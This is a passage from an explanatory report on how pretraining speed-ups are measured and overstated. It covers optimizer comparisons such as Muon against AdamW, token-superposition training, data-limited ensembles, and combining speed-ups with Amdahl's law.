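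Wen and colleagues also report that SOAP and Kron overtake Muon in long runs, but the gaps are too small to establish a ranking. At 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, SOAP and Kron led by at most 0.002 nats. In the separately tabulated runs at 16 times the ratio, SOAP led by 0.001 nats.

Rankings also changed within runs. As the learning rate fell, the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once, and some methods that initially improved fastest levelled off early. Tuning could change the order too. On the 520-million-parameter model at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over MARS.

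### A benchmark with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar study at the same time and ranked the optimizers differently. On their largest model, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix was best and MARS was second. AdEMAMix is a version of AdamW with a second, much slower running average of past gradients. SOAP beat AdamW up to about the Chinchilla ratio but fell behind in longer runs, whereas in Wen's study SOAP stayed ahead even at 16 times that ratio.

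Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on a 124-million-parameter model with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Muon and similar optimizers have a smaller advantage over AdamW when batches are small. Wen and colleagues add that AdEMAMix and MARS average away gradient noise and should therefore do best with small, noisy batches.

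That last argument does not fit MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that it did poorly with a batch of 16,000 tokens and improved as the batch grew, ranking second at 262,000 tokens on the small model and at 1 million on the large one.

Learning rates better explain the results at 720 million parameters, where the batches were about as large as Wen's. Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002 at that size, which they carried over from smaller models and did not retune for some optimizers. In Wen's tests at 520 million parameters, the best rates were generally 0.004 to 0.008. In Semenov's own sweep at 124 million parameters, both SOAP and Moonshot's version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tested, so their best rates may be higher.

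Weight decay can also decide the outcome of a comparison. The original Muon applied none to the main weight matrices. Semenov and colleagues found that Moonshot's version, which applies it to all parameters, did much better at all three model sizes they tried. For most optimizers, a high weight decay of 0.5 worked best in short runs and the usual 0.1 worked best in long ones. A value tuned on a short test can therefore make an optimizer perform worse in the full run.

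Semenov and colleagues also re-examined SOAP's lead over AdamW in a setting close to that of the original SOAP paper, with 583 million parameters and batches of 2 million tokens. They made three changes to the common settings: lowering the learning rate to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, raising the weight decay to 0.1, and dropping an extra penalty term from the loss. Together, these changes put AdamW ahead of SOAP at the Chinchilla ratio, although none of them is specific to either optimizer.

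### Whether the gains have to shrink

Wen and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula separately to AdamW and Muon and extrapolated to 7 billion parameters. At the Chinchilla ratio, the predicted loss is higher for Muon (2.573) than for AdamW (2.571). That gap is smaller than the fits' typical errors of 0.005 and 0.003, so Muon could be slightly ahead, slightly behind or level.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* attributes the shrinking gains to settings that do not suit larger models. Its experiments used models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained at the Chinchilla ratio. Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo kept a compute multiplier of about 1.4x at every size when the learning rate and weight decay were adjusted correctly for the model's width (the number of values each layer passes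 on for each token). With unchanged settings, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew.

The reason lies in how weight decay works. At each step, an optimizer changes a weight matrix W as follows:

$$W_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)W - \eta u$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and u the optimizer's update. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, and in the experiments the best value of ηλ fell in proportion to 1/width. AdamW's best learning rate falls at about that rate, so λ can stay the same. Muon's best learning rate for the main matrices stays roughly constant as the model gets wider, so keeping λ constant too makes the weight decay too strong.

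This could explain some of the decline in Wen's study. Wen and colleagues treated the learning rate as the only Muon setting that needed retuning at larger sizes, so Muon's weight decay was still 0.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, while AdamW's was retuned and rose to 0.2. If so, their careful search left Muon slightly under-tuned, rather than the AdamW baseline.

The experiments behind the steady 1.4x tuned every optimizer thoroughly only at 190 million parameters. For larger models they relied on hyperparameters predicted by scaling rules, though doubling or halving the predicted values did not help. They also covered only one training length, so the fairest comparison among Wen's results at 1.2 billion parameters is the 1.18x at the Chinchilla ratio, not the 1.1x from the longest run.

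#### Hyperball

In the second *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* paper, from June 2026, Wen and colleagues offer a way to keep the gains at larger sizes. Modern language models repeatedly rescale the values that pass between their layers, so doubling every entry in a weight matrix often changes the output very little. The output depends mostly on the matrix's direction. The angle the matrix turns in one step depends on how large the update is relative to the matrix. Weight decay affects that angle only indirectly, by keeping the matrix from growing.

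Their method, Hyperball, controls the angle directly. It gives every update a fixed length relative to the matrix, then rescales the matrix to the size it had at the start of training:

$$W_{\text{new}} = R \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\big(W - \eta R \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(u)\big)$$

R is the initial size of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and Norm divides a matrix by its size. Hyperball can wrap around AdamW, Muon or another optimizer.

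On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a token ratio of 1.2x to 1.3x over AdamW, against about 1.1x for Muon with ordinary weight decay. The advantage grew as training went from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. Hyperball also made settings easier to reuse. The best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 as small test models became deeper or wider, compared with 2 to 4 for ordinary AdamW and Muon.

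The new paper reproduces the earlier 1.1x figure. Its results suggest that the decline comes from how weight decay behaves at larger sizes, not from treating weights as matrices.

The evidence at 8 billion parameters is weaker. After 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball had a loss 0.04 nats lower than AdamW's, but Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand. By the AdamW formula from their first paper, that gap would mean a token ratio of about 2.2x. A jump from 1.3x to 2.2x between 1.2 and 8 billion parameters would be surprising, and an under-tuned AdamW is a simpler explanation for much of the increase.

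#### An apparent decline that hides a growing gain

A gain can seem to shrink while it is actually growing. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested, on very small mixture-of-experts models, a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the new one was 0.035 bits per byte better on the smallest model, a compute multiplier of 1.52x. After Xin jointly tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both versions, the lead fell to 0.0026 bits per byte and the multiplier to 1.03x.

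| Parameters used per token | Lead with shared settings | Lead after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

(The tuned leads in the table come from a simpler search that Xin could repeat at every size, which is why the first differs from 0.0026.)

The shared settings suited ordinary Muon badly, but less so on the larger models. The lead over it at those settings therefore shrank as the models grew, although the lead with tuned settings rose. The two larger models had only one run per setting, and Xin's largest model is far too small to support conclusions about production models. But the pattern shows that a gain that shrinks with model size at fixed settings is poor evidence of how the gain changes with good settings.

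Muon may still face a separate limit at very large sizes because its five rounds of matrix multiplication are only an approximation. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) finds that this approximation remains accurate enough for most layers as models grow, but that some late layers will need more rounds or better-chosen coefficients. Without such a change, Muon's updates could get worse with size even if the learning rate and weight decay were right. DeepSeek-V4, a recent large model, uses ten rounds.

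### Moonshot's 2x and other evidence at scale

Moonshot made the most influential claim for Muon. As *MuonAll* (2025) describes, Moonshot added weight decay to Muon and adjusted the size of its updates. It then used the optimizer to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters (3 billion active per token), on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot measured the factor of two on much smaller models, with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained at compute-optimal length.

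Wen and colleagues object that AdamW's learning rate in those tests, 0.0008 to 0.0009, was well below the best values in their own experiments. They add that neither run in the comparison on mixture-of-experts models had fully lowered its learning rate, which may have favoured Muon.

The low rate is linked to the adjustment of Muon's update size. If Muon's updates are about as large as AdamW's, both optimizers can use the same learning rate and weight decay, which saves a second search. But the shared rate may suit Muon and still be too low for AdamW. *Muon*, the 2025 paper that found Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's FLOPs, matched update sizes in the same way, so its agreement with Moonshot is weaker support than agreement between two independently tuned studies would be.

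Other estimates of Muon's advantage are lower:

- Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* concludes that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a ratio of 1.11x to 1.18x.
- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds a compute multiplier of 1.55x for Muon. A variant that handles the size and direction of weights separately, an idea close to Hyperball's, reaches 2.01x. Both figures come from fitted curves that assume the loss could eventually fall to zero.

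For very large runs, there is good evidence that Muon works but little about how much it saves. Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026) trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens and found that both SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. That counts against the idea that the advantage vanishes at 7 billion parameters. However, they carried learning rates from one optimizer to another by matching update sizes. The developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all chose Muon, which suggests they expected it to be worthwhile.

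A gain in tokens may also disappear when training is measured in time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image-generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. After the same number of steps, Muon had the lower loss at every size. But Muon's steps took longer, so AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time, although Muon eventually reached a lower loss.

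In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal on language models with 18 and 34 million parameters. Averaged over the whole run, Muon's loss was 3–4% lower at equal data, but AdamW's was 3–7% lower at equal time. With the standard Muon code, the optimizer took more than half the training time, mainly because the batches were very small (4,096 tokens) and the software was unoptimised.

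### Why the same two optimizers give 1.7x and 1.1x

The NanoGPT speedrun has a separate track for optimizers, which fixes the model and the text and counts the steps needed to reach a validation loss of about 3.28. The Hyperball paper lists several results:

| Optimizer | Steps | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 | 1x |
| AdamW with Hyperball | 4,875 | 1.15x |
| Muon, tuned | 3,325 | 1.69x |
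| Muon with Hyperball | 3,325 | 1.69x |
| A SOAP variant with Hyperball | 3,125 | 1.80x |

Tuned Muon is about 1.7x as fast as AdamW here, while Wen's longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters gave 1.1x. Both can be accurate.

Model size accounts for part of the difference. The speedrun uses a small model, and Wen and colleagues also found larger gains on small models, up to 1.4x at 130 million parameters. Dividing 1.7 by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 1.2 to explain.

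Tuning probably accounts for some of Muon's advantage over AdamW. The AdamW figure comes from a single run, while contestants have competed to improve Muon and its variants. Adding Hyperball to AdamW cut the number of steps to 4,875 and gave a slightly lower loss than the other entries. Against that stronger baseline, Muon's advantage is 1.47x.

The targets also differ. The speedrun measures the steps a small model needs to reach one moderate loss. Wen and colleagues measure how many more tokens AdamW would need to match Muon's loss after 193 billion tokens, when AdamW's loss was already down to 2.752. Counting steps rather than tokens matters less, because the two ratios are the same when both optimizers use the same batch size, although a large shared batch can itself favour Muon.

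The speedrun's 1.7x is a better guide for a short training run of a small model. For a model with a billion parameters or more, 1.1x to 1.4x is safer, and the higher end is plausible only if the weight decay and learning rate suit the model's size.

### What fair tuning requires and costs

A fair comparison tunes each optimizer separately, because good settings for one can be poor for another. In Wen's tests, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. The search has to cover at least the learning rate, weight decay, warmup and batch size, and its range has to widen whenever the best value is the highest or lowest tried.

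Some settings need tuning together. Xin notes that good combinations of learning rate and weight decay lie along a narrow diagonal, since their product largely determines how training behaves. Someone who changes only one at a time can get stuck, because raising the learning rate may look harmful unless they also lower the weight decay. The method that Wen and colleagues used has this weakness, although they repeated the search until nothing improved.

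Good settings for a small model also have to be checked on a large one. When Xin used the two smaller models to predict the best settings for the largest, the predicted product of learning rate and weight decay was 1.3 to 1.5 times the best value. This error raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for ordinary weight decay and 0.0020 for the new version, which are large shares of the 0.0051 gap between the two methods.

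The compute needed for tuning rises quickly with model size. Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models and used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, although their largest model had only 720 million parameters. Wen's check of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters lists 20 runs of about 24 billion tokens each. Together, these runs processed 2.5 times as many tokens as the longest run at that size, but covered only one optimizer at one training length. Such a search would take too much compute for any developer to run on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so studies depend heavily on scaling rules.

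A smaller search can still remove most of the error. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each of four small language and image tasks, then calculated how much worse the result would have been with fewer settings.

| Settings tried | AdamW's expected shortfall | Muon's expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The shortfall is the increase in average loss over the best of the 23 settings. Most of the benefit came from the first five tries, but the remaining shortfall was still large compared with the differences between optimizers. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lead at the Chinchilla ratio was only 0.7% of the loss. A handful of trials is enough to show that a claimed 2x speedup is false, but not to distinguish a 1.1x speedup from a 1.2x one.

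## Fewer hours for more tokens: the case of token superposition

Token-superposition training saves hours by using more tokens, unlike the optimizers in the previous section, which save hours by needing fewer. The AI company Nous Research made the headline claim of a "2–3× wall-clock speedup" on a May 2026 web page, *Efficient pretraining with token superposition*. The full results behind the claim are in the company's paper, *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026). In the paper's largest test, the method took well under half as many hours as the baseline and used almost twice as much text.

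### How the method works

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and ordinarily processes one embedding per position. For the first part of the run, token superposition divides the text into bags of s neighbouring tokens and averages the embeddings in each bag, so the model processes one bag per position. At each position, the model predicts the next bag instead of the next token.

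The model still gives a single set of probabilities, and the loss averages the usual loss over the s tokens in the next bag:

$$\text{bag loss} = -\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\ln p(y_j)$$

Here p(y_j) is the probability the model gives to the j-th token of that bag. With bags of two, the model might receive the average of "the" and "cat" and have to give high probabilities to both "sat" and "on", regardless of their order. Even a perfect predictor can give each a probability of only 1/2. For a bag of s different tokens, the loss can't fall below ln s, or about 1.8 nats for a bag of six, so losses from this phase are not comparable with ordinary ones.

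After a share r of the steps, training returns to single tokens. The loss jumps by 1 to 2 nats at the switch and recovers within a few thousand steps. The finished model has the same architecture as the baseline and takes the same compute to run.

The second phase depends on the embeddings and output layer from the first. When Peng and colleagues replaced both with random numbers at the start of that phase, a 3-billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 2.938 nats instead of 2.676. Ordinary training for the same number of steps reached 2.808.

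Averaging makes a sequence s times shorter. Peng and colleagues compensate by giving the model s times as much text per step, so a step in the first phase takes about as much arithmetic as an ordinary one. Compared with an ordinary run of the same number of steps, the whole run therefore reads more text by a factor of

$$\text{text multiplier} = s\,r + (1 - r)$$

With bags of six for 30% of the steps, the multiplier is 6 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.5.

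### Three readings of the same results

The table gives the results for the two larger models. The 3-billion-parameter model is dense, and the 10-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses 1 billion parameters per token. B200-hours are device-hours on NVIDIA's B200 chip.

| Model | Recipe | Steps | Tokens | B200-hours | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Baseline | 20,000 | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 |
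| 3 billion | Baseline | 36,000 | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |
| 3 billion | Baseline | 50,000 | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 |
| 3 billion | Superposition | 20,000 | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| 10 billion | Baseline | 125,000 | 1.05 trillion | 12,311 | 2.252 |
| 10 billion | Superposition | 49,983 | 2 trillion | 4,768 | 2.236 |

At 3 billion parameters, three baselines allow three comparisons:

- **Equal hours:** superposition ends 0.132 nats lower than the baseline after 247 hours, having read 2.5 times as much text.
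- **Equal loss:** superposition takes 1.8x fewer hours than the 36,000-step baseline but 1.4x more text.
- **Equal tokens:** the baseline wins, 2.640 to 2.676, but takes 2.5 times as many hours.

At 10 billion parameters, superposition used 2.6x fewer hours and 1.9x more tokens to reach a slightly lower loss. On the 64 GPUs that Peng and colleagues used for their larger models, that is about 3 days instead of 8. The token ratio defined earlier is about 0.5x, so the new recipe is half as fast when measured in tokens. There is no 10-billion-parameter baseline trained on 2 trillion tokens, so we can't compare the recipes at equal tokens at that size.

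The number of steps fell by 2.5x, and the hours fell slightly more because the new run's average step took about 3% less time. Nothing in the method explains the shorter step time, so the paper's figure of "up to a 2.5x reduction" is safer to use.

#### What "matched FLOPs" means

Nous Research claims the speed-up "at matched FLOPs", which refers to the FLOPs in one step. Over the whole run, the 10-billion-parameter model's baseline used 2.5 times as many FLOPs because it took 2.5 times as many steps. If the totals had been equal, doubling the speed on the same chips would have required doubling their utilisation.

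The rule of 6 overestimates compute here if D counts tokens. With 1 billion active parameters and 2 trillion tokens, it gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs for the new run, about twice the baseline's 6.3 × 10²¹. But each position holds 16 tokens in the first phase, so the model processed only about 420 billion positions in the whole run, which required about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

#### Where the web page and the paper differ

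One caption on the web page gives a bag size of 8 for the 3-billion-parameter run, while the paper gives 6. The paper's figure is correct, because bags of 8 would have required 130 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. The page also says the run matched the 36,000-step baseline on "a similar wall-clock budget", but its table lists 247 hours for the run and 443 for the baseline. This 1.8x speedup is below the advertised range of 2x to 3x.

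The page also overstates the benchmark results. It describes gains of a point or more on each of four tests for the largest model, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose by only 0.4 points. Of the eight tests listed in the paper, superposition did better on seven and slightly worse on OpenBookQA (43.2 against 44.0).

### How far to trust the 2.5x

Peng and colleagues avoid the unfinished-schedule error, because every run lowers its learning rate over its last 10% of steps.

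Tuning is a greater concern. The paper reports a search for the best learning rate only on models with 270 and 600 million parameters, where it was 0.001 to 0.002. The larger models used recommended values of 0.0002 and 0.0003, because a search would have taken too much compute. The results at 3 billion parameters suggest that 0.0002 was too low for short runs. Going from 42 to 75 billion tokens lowered that baseline's loss by 0.131 nats, while five times as much text lowered the 270-million-parameter baseline's loss by only 0.120. Both recipes used the same rate, so it is hard to tell whether a better one would raise or lower the 1.8x figure.

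At 10 billion parameters, the new run's final loss was 0.016 nats lower than the baseline's, so the speed-up would still be at least 2.5x if better tuning lowered the baseline's loss by up to 0.016 nats more than the new run's. That margin is not large, since a single bad AdamW setting raised the loss by between 0.005 and 0.041 nats in tests by Wen and colleagues.

Each setting also had only one run, so seed noise could account for part of the 0.016-nat gap, though it matters little for gaps of 0.07 nats or more. The losses are training losses, but this matters little if neither run repeated its text, and the benchmark scores are broadly consistent with them.

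Results from the smaller models are some evidence that the gain lasts. At 270 million parameters, superposition's lead in loss shrank from 0.070 nats after 20,000 steps to 0.044 after 100,000, but the speed-up probably did not shrink. The refitted Chinchilla curve used earlier converts these leads to speed-ups of 2.3x and 2.6x in steps, and it predicts the 0.120-nat difference between the two baselines almost exactly.

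No independent group appears to have repeated the 10-billion-parameter comparison. The closest outside use is in *Byte Language Models* (2026), where Wang, Luo and colleagues trained models that read bytes instead of tokens. They used bags of four for the first 30% of training, which gave the models 1.9 times as much text. At equal compute, combining superposition with extra embeddings for short byte sequences lowered the loss, more for byte models than for ordinary ones. They did not report the effect of superposition alone or a speed-up in hours, so their results support the method but not the 2.5x figure.

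### The same algorithm at half the cost

*Beyond Next Token Prediction* (Shao, Meng and Zhou, 2024) provided better independent evidence two years earlier. It introduced patch-level training, in which a "patch" is the same thing as a bag. Peng and colleagues call the two methods "algorithmically identical" and say they learned of the earlier work only after completing their own.

The two groups describe the trade from opposite sides. Shao and colleagues keep the text fixed and let the steps become cheaper. If a fraction λ of the text goes through in patches of K tokens, the cost relative to ordinary training is

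$$\text{cost} = \frac{\lambda}{K} + (1 - \lambda)$$

Using patches of four for two thirds of the text takes 1/6 + 1/3, or one half, of the compute needed to train on the same text without patches. In Nous Research's terms, the same run has s = 4 and spends a third of its compute in the first phase, so r = 1/3 and the text multiplier is 2. The two formulas are reciprocals, so a developer can use the same algorithm to halve the compute for a fixed text or double the text for a fixed compute.

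The saving in hours is slightly smaller. Shao and colleagues measured a 3.5x throughput gain in the first phase instead of 4x, because data loading was slower and GPUs exchanged gradients more often. The total time was therefore about 0.523 of the baseline's, a 1.9x speed-up. Peng and colleagues avoid much of this overhead by keeping the steps at full size.

#### Who wins at equal tokens

Nous Research states that superposition loses to the baseline at equal tokens. Shao and colleagues found that it can win, with half the compute. They varied the model size with 360 billion tokens of text, and varied the amount of text for the smallest model. Sorting their results by tokens per parameter shows a clear pattern:

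| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Baseline loss | Patch-level loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 45 billion | 122 | 2.526 | 2.553 | +0.027 |
| 2.7 billion | 360 billion | 133 | 1.961 | 1.980 | +0.019 |
| 370 million | 90 billion | 243 | 2.460 | 2.468 | +0.008 |
| 1.3 billion | 360 billion | 277 | 2.102 | 2.108 | +0.006 |
| 780 million | 360 billion | 462 | 2.217 | 2.208 | −0.009 |
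| 370 million | 180 billion | 486 | 2.423 | 2.413 | −0.010 |
| 370 million | 360 billion | 973 | 2.392 | 2.368 | −0.024 |

The baseline reaches a lower loss than patch-level training below about 300 tokens per parameter, and a higher loss above about 450. Nous Research's 3-billion-parameter model fits this pattern despite its different settings. At 35 tokens per parameter, the baseline's loss was 0.036 nats lower.

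Shao and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough ordinary text in the second phase to adapt to single tokens, and that a larger model needs more of it. But the differences are small and come from single runs. All the models used a learning rate of 0.0003, which may have been too low for the baselines.

The choice of s and r also matters. Peng and colleagues trained 270-million-parameter models for 20,000 steps with many combinations of the two. Every run in the next table took about the same number of hours. The last column uses the refitted Chinchilla curve to estimate the loss the baseline would reach if it trained long enough to see the same amount of text.

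| Bag size | Share of steps | Tokens | Final loss | Estimated baseline loss on the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bags | – | 42 billion | 3.212 | 3.212 |
| 2 | 10% | 46 billion | 3.185 | 3.203 |
| 4 | 10% | 55 billion | 3.155 | 3.188 |
| 6 | 30% | 105 billion | 3.142 | 3.135 |
| 16 | 30% | 231 billion | 3.148 | 3.087 |

Bags of four for a tenth of the steps gave more than 80% of the improvement that bags of six gave, and used 30% more text than the baseline instead of 150% more. By this estimate, the setting with bags of four beats the baseline on tokens as well as hours. With bags of 16, the extra text was mostly wasted. Shao and colleagues saw the same effect when they kept the compute fixed. Patches of eight used twice as much text as patches of four in the first phase and gave almost the same loss.

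Predicting the next bag of tokens helps even without extra text. Peng and colleagues also trained a model that read single tokens, as usual, but predicted the next bag. It beat the baseline, though by less than the full method. A similar change helped set a record of 119.76 seconds in the NanoGPT speedrun.

So superposition doesn't have to use more tokens to save hours. It does at the settings behind the 2.5x figure, which Peng and colleagues chose because they assumed that compute is scarcer than text.

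### When text is scarce

That assumption may not hold for long. *Pre-training under infinite compute* estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute that developers spend on pre-training grows fourfold. The Stanford paper is therefore about how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text, however much compute that takes. Each recipe gets 200 million tokens.

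The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. This soon fails because the model memorises the text. Too many passes over the text raised the validation loss of a 300-million-parameter model. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes.

Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. The best values for the two largest models were 3.2, more than 30 times the conventional 0.1. With the learning rate and number of passes tuned too, larger models now always did better, and the losses followed

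$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43. The researchers compare recipes by such limits, because with unlimited compute only the lowest attainable loss matters.

Training several models and averaging their predictions, called ensembling, lowered the limit further. An ensemble of two 300-million-parameter models did better than a single model with 600 million parameters. The models in an ensemble start from different weights and read the text in different orders, so they learn somewhat different things.

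| Recipe | Best loss on 200 million tokens | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1x |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29x |
| Ensembles, unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 | 5.17x |

Data efficiency here means the amount of text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new recipe used. It resembles the token ratio but counts each piece of text once, even if the model reads it many times. The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. Among the models the researchers trained, the best single model reached 2.09x, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models reached 3.75x.

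That ensemble saves text by using more compute. At the settings the researchers generally used for ensembles, each of the five models would read the 200 million tokens 16 times, so together they would process 16 billion tokens. With the same compute, a developer with plenty of text could train one such model on 16 billion different tokens and would almost certainly get a much lower loss. Running the ensemble also takes five times as much arithmetic as running one of its members.

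Distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others, removes most of that later compute. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. Distillation requires even more training compute, because the eight models have to be trained first.

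They also continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. The paper counts this as a 17.5x gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings. On 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the 17.5x probably comes from better tuning.

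It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to large runs. The researchers tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the advantage to stay about the same beyond that, but developers now train on trillions.

### Contests with a fixed text

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest validation loss wins. One track has almost no limit on compute, while others allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100s. The table lists some results up to early May 2026.

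| Entry | Time | GPU-hours | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline, one 2.7-billion-parameter model | 47 minutes | 6.3 | 3.402 |
| Eight such models averaged | 6.7 hours | 54 | 3.264 |
| 15-minute record | 14.7 minutes | 2.0 | 3.332 |
| One-hour record | 59 minutes | 7.9 | 3.195 |
| Two-hour record | 118 minutes | 15.7 | 3.144 |
| Unlimited record | 68 hours on 32 GPUs | 2,176 | 3.001 |

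Some of the progress saves both text and time. The one-hour record beats the early ensemble of eight with about a seventh of the GPU-hours, through changes such as a better model design, weight averaging and a schedule for the weight decay. But the unlimited record took about 280 times as many GPU-hours as the one-hour record to lower the loss by another 0.19 nats. The unlimited record would do badly in a comparison of hours, though it is the better recipe for someone who has only 100 million tokens.

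*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for the text saved. Its method gets many models from a few long runs. Within each run, the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and the method saves a model at every low point. Each new model also learns from the predictions of the one before it. The method then tests the models on a small set of separate text to choose how much each one counts in the average.

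| Recipe | Total passes over the text | Validation loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10x |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12x |
| q0, longer | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9x |

Data efficiency is measured relative to nanochat's ordinary recipe. Going from 256 to 960 passes required almost four times as much training but raised data efficiency by only about 8%, so saving more text this way soon requires much more training.

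These figures give a rough estimate of how many more GPU-hours it takes to reach the same loss with less text. Q Labs puts a single pass with nanochat's recipe at a hundredth of the one-hour track's compute, or about 0.08 GPU-hours. A loss of 3.00 corresponds to about 12 times as much text, which would take about 1 GPU-hour to train on with the same model, or about 12 with a model 12 times as large. The unlimited Slowrun record took 2,176 GPU-hours to reach that loss, so it used about a twelfth of the text but at least 180 times as many GPU-hours.

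Mandal and colleagues also report that q0 matches the eight separate models after 56 passes instead of 256, a 4.6x reduction. But when a model learns from its predecessor, the predecessor must also process the text, which adds about 2 operations per parameter to the usual 6. If every step did this, the reduction in FLOPs would be about 3.4x. The 56-pass result also averages more models than the baseline. With eight models, q0 needs 67 passes, a 3.8x reduction before counting the predecessor's operations.

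### Choosing what to save

For a developer who can get more text, whether superposition saves money depends on the text's price. At 10 billion parameters, superposition saved 7,543 B200-hours and used about 940 billion extra tokens, a saving of about 8 B200-hours per extra billion tokens. At an assumed $4 per B200-hour, superposition is cheaper if another billion tokens of equally good text costs less than about $32. At 3 billion parameters, the saving was just under 7 B200-hours per extra billion tokens.

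A developer who has run out of new text can repeat old text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text. The superposition run's 2 trillion tokens would be just under two passes over the baseline's 1.05 trillion. If repetition did as little harm with superposition, the developer could save most of the hours without finding more text.

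Shao and colleagues tested this on their smallest model, though nobody seems to have tried it at 10 billion parameters. They trained on the same 60 billion tokens six times, using patches for the first four passes. The model's perplexity (e raised to the power of its loss) on Wikipedia text was 10.5, compared with 11.0 for ordinary training on the same six passes and 10.9 for ordinary training on 360 billion different tokens. In that test, the method halved the compute without needing more text. Nous Research's warning that superposition is "actively counterproductive" when text is scarce is therefore too broad. The warning applies best when compute is so plentiful that saving hours no longer matters.

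## When many improvements are combined into one number

A new recipe usually changes many things at once, such as the model's design, the optimizer, the number format and the training text. Multiplying the separate speed-ups, say 1.2x, 1.5x and 2x to get 3.6x, assumes that each change speeds up training by the same factor with or without the others. This assumption is often false, and in two studies that also measured the combined speed-up, the product was up to about three times the measured value.

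### Savings on one part of a step

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. Suppose it takes 20% of the time of each step, and new code makes it three times as fast. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the overall speed-up:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the part's share of the step and s is the speed-up of that part. The step now takes 0.8 + 0.067 = 0.867 of its former time, so the overall speed-up is 1.15x. Even if attention took no time at all, the overall speed-up would be only 1.25x.

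If a new number format also doubles the speed of the other matrix multiplications, which take 60% of the step, that change alone would give a 1.43x speed-up. With both changes, the step takes 0.067 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.567 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.76x. Multiplying the two overall speed-ups gives 1.65x, which is slightly too low because each change shrinks the rest of the step and so increases the speed-up from the other. Multiplying 3 by 2 gives 6x, which is far too high.

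The share p varies between runs. Attention's share grows with context length, so the same code can give very different speed-ups. Byrnes (2026) notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that FlashAttention, which computes attention with less memory traffic, made some training set-ups three times as fast but helped others less.

A token ratio and a throughput gain, by contrast, do multiply, as long as neither affects the other.

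### Changes that overlap or depend on each other

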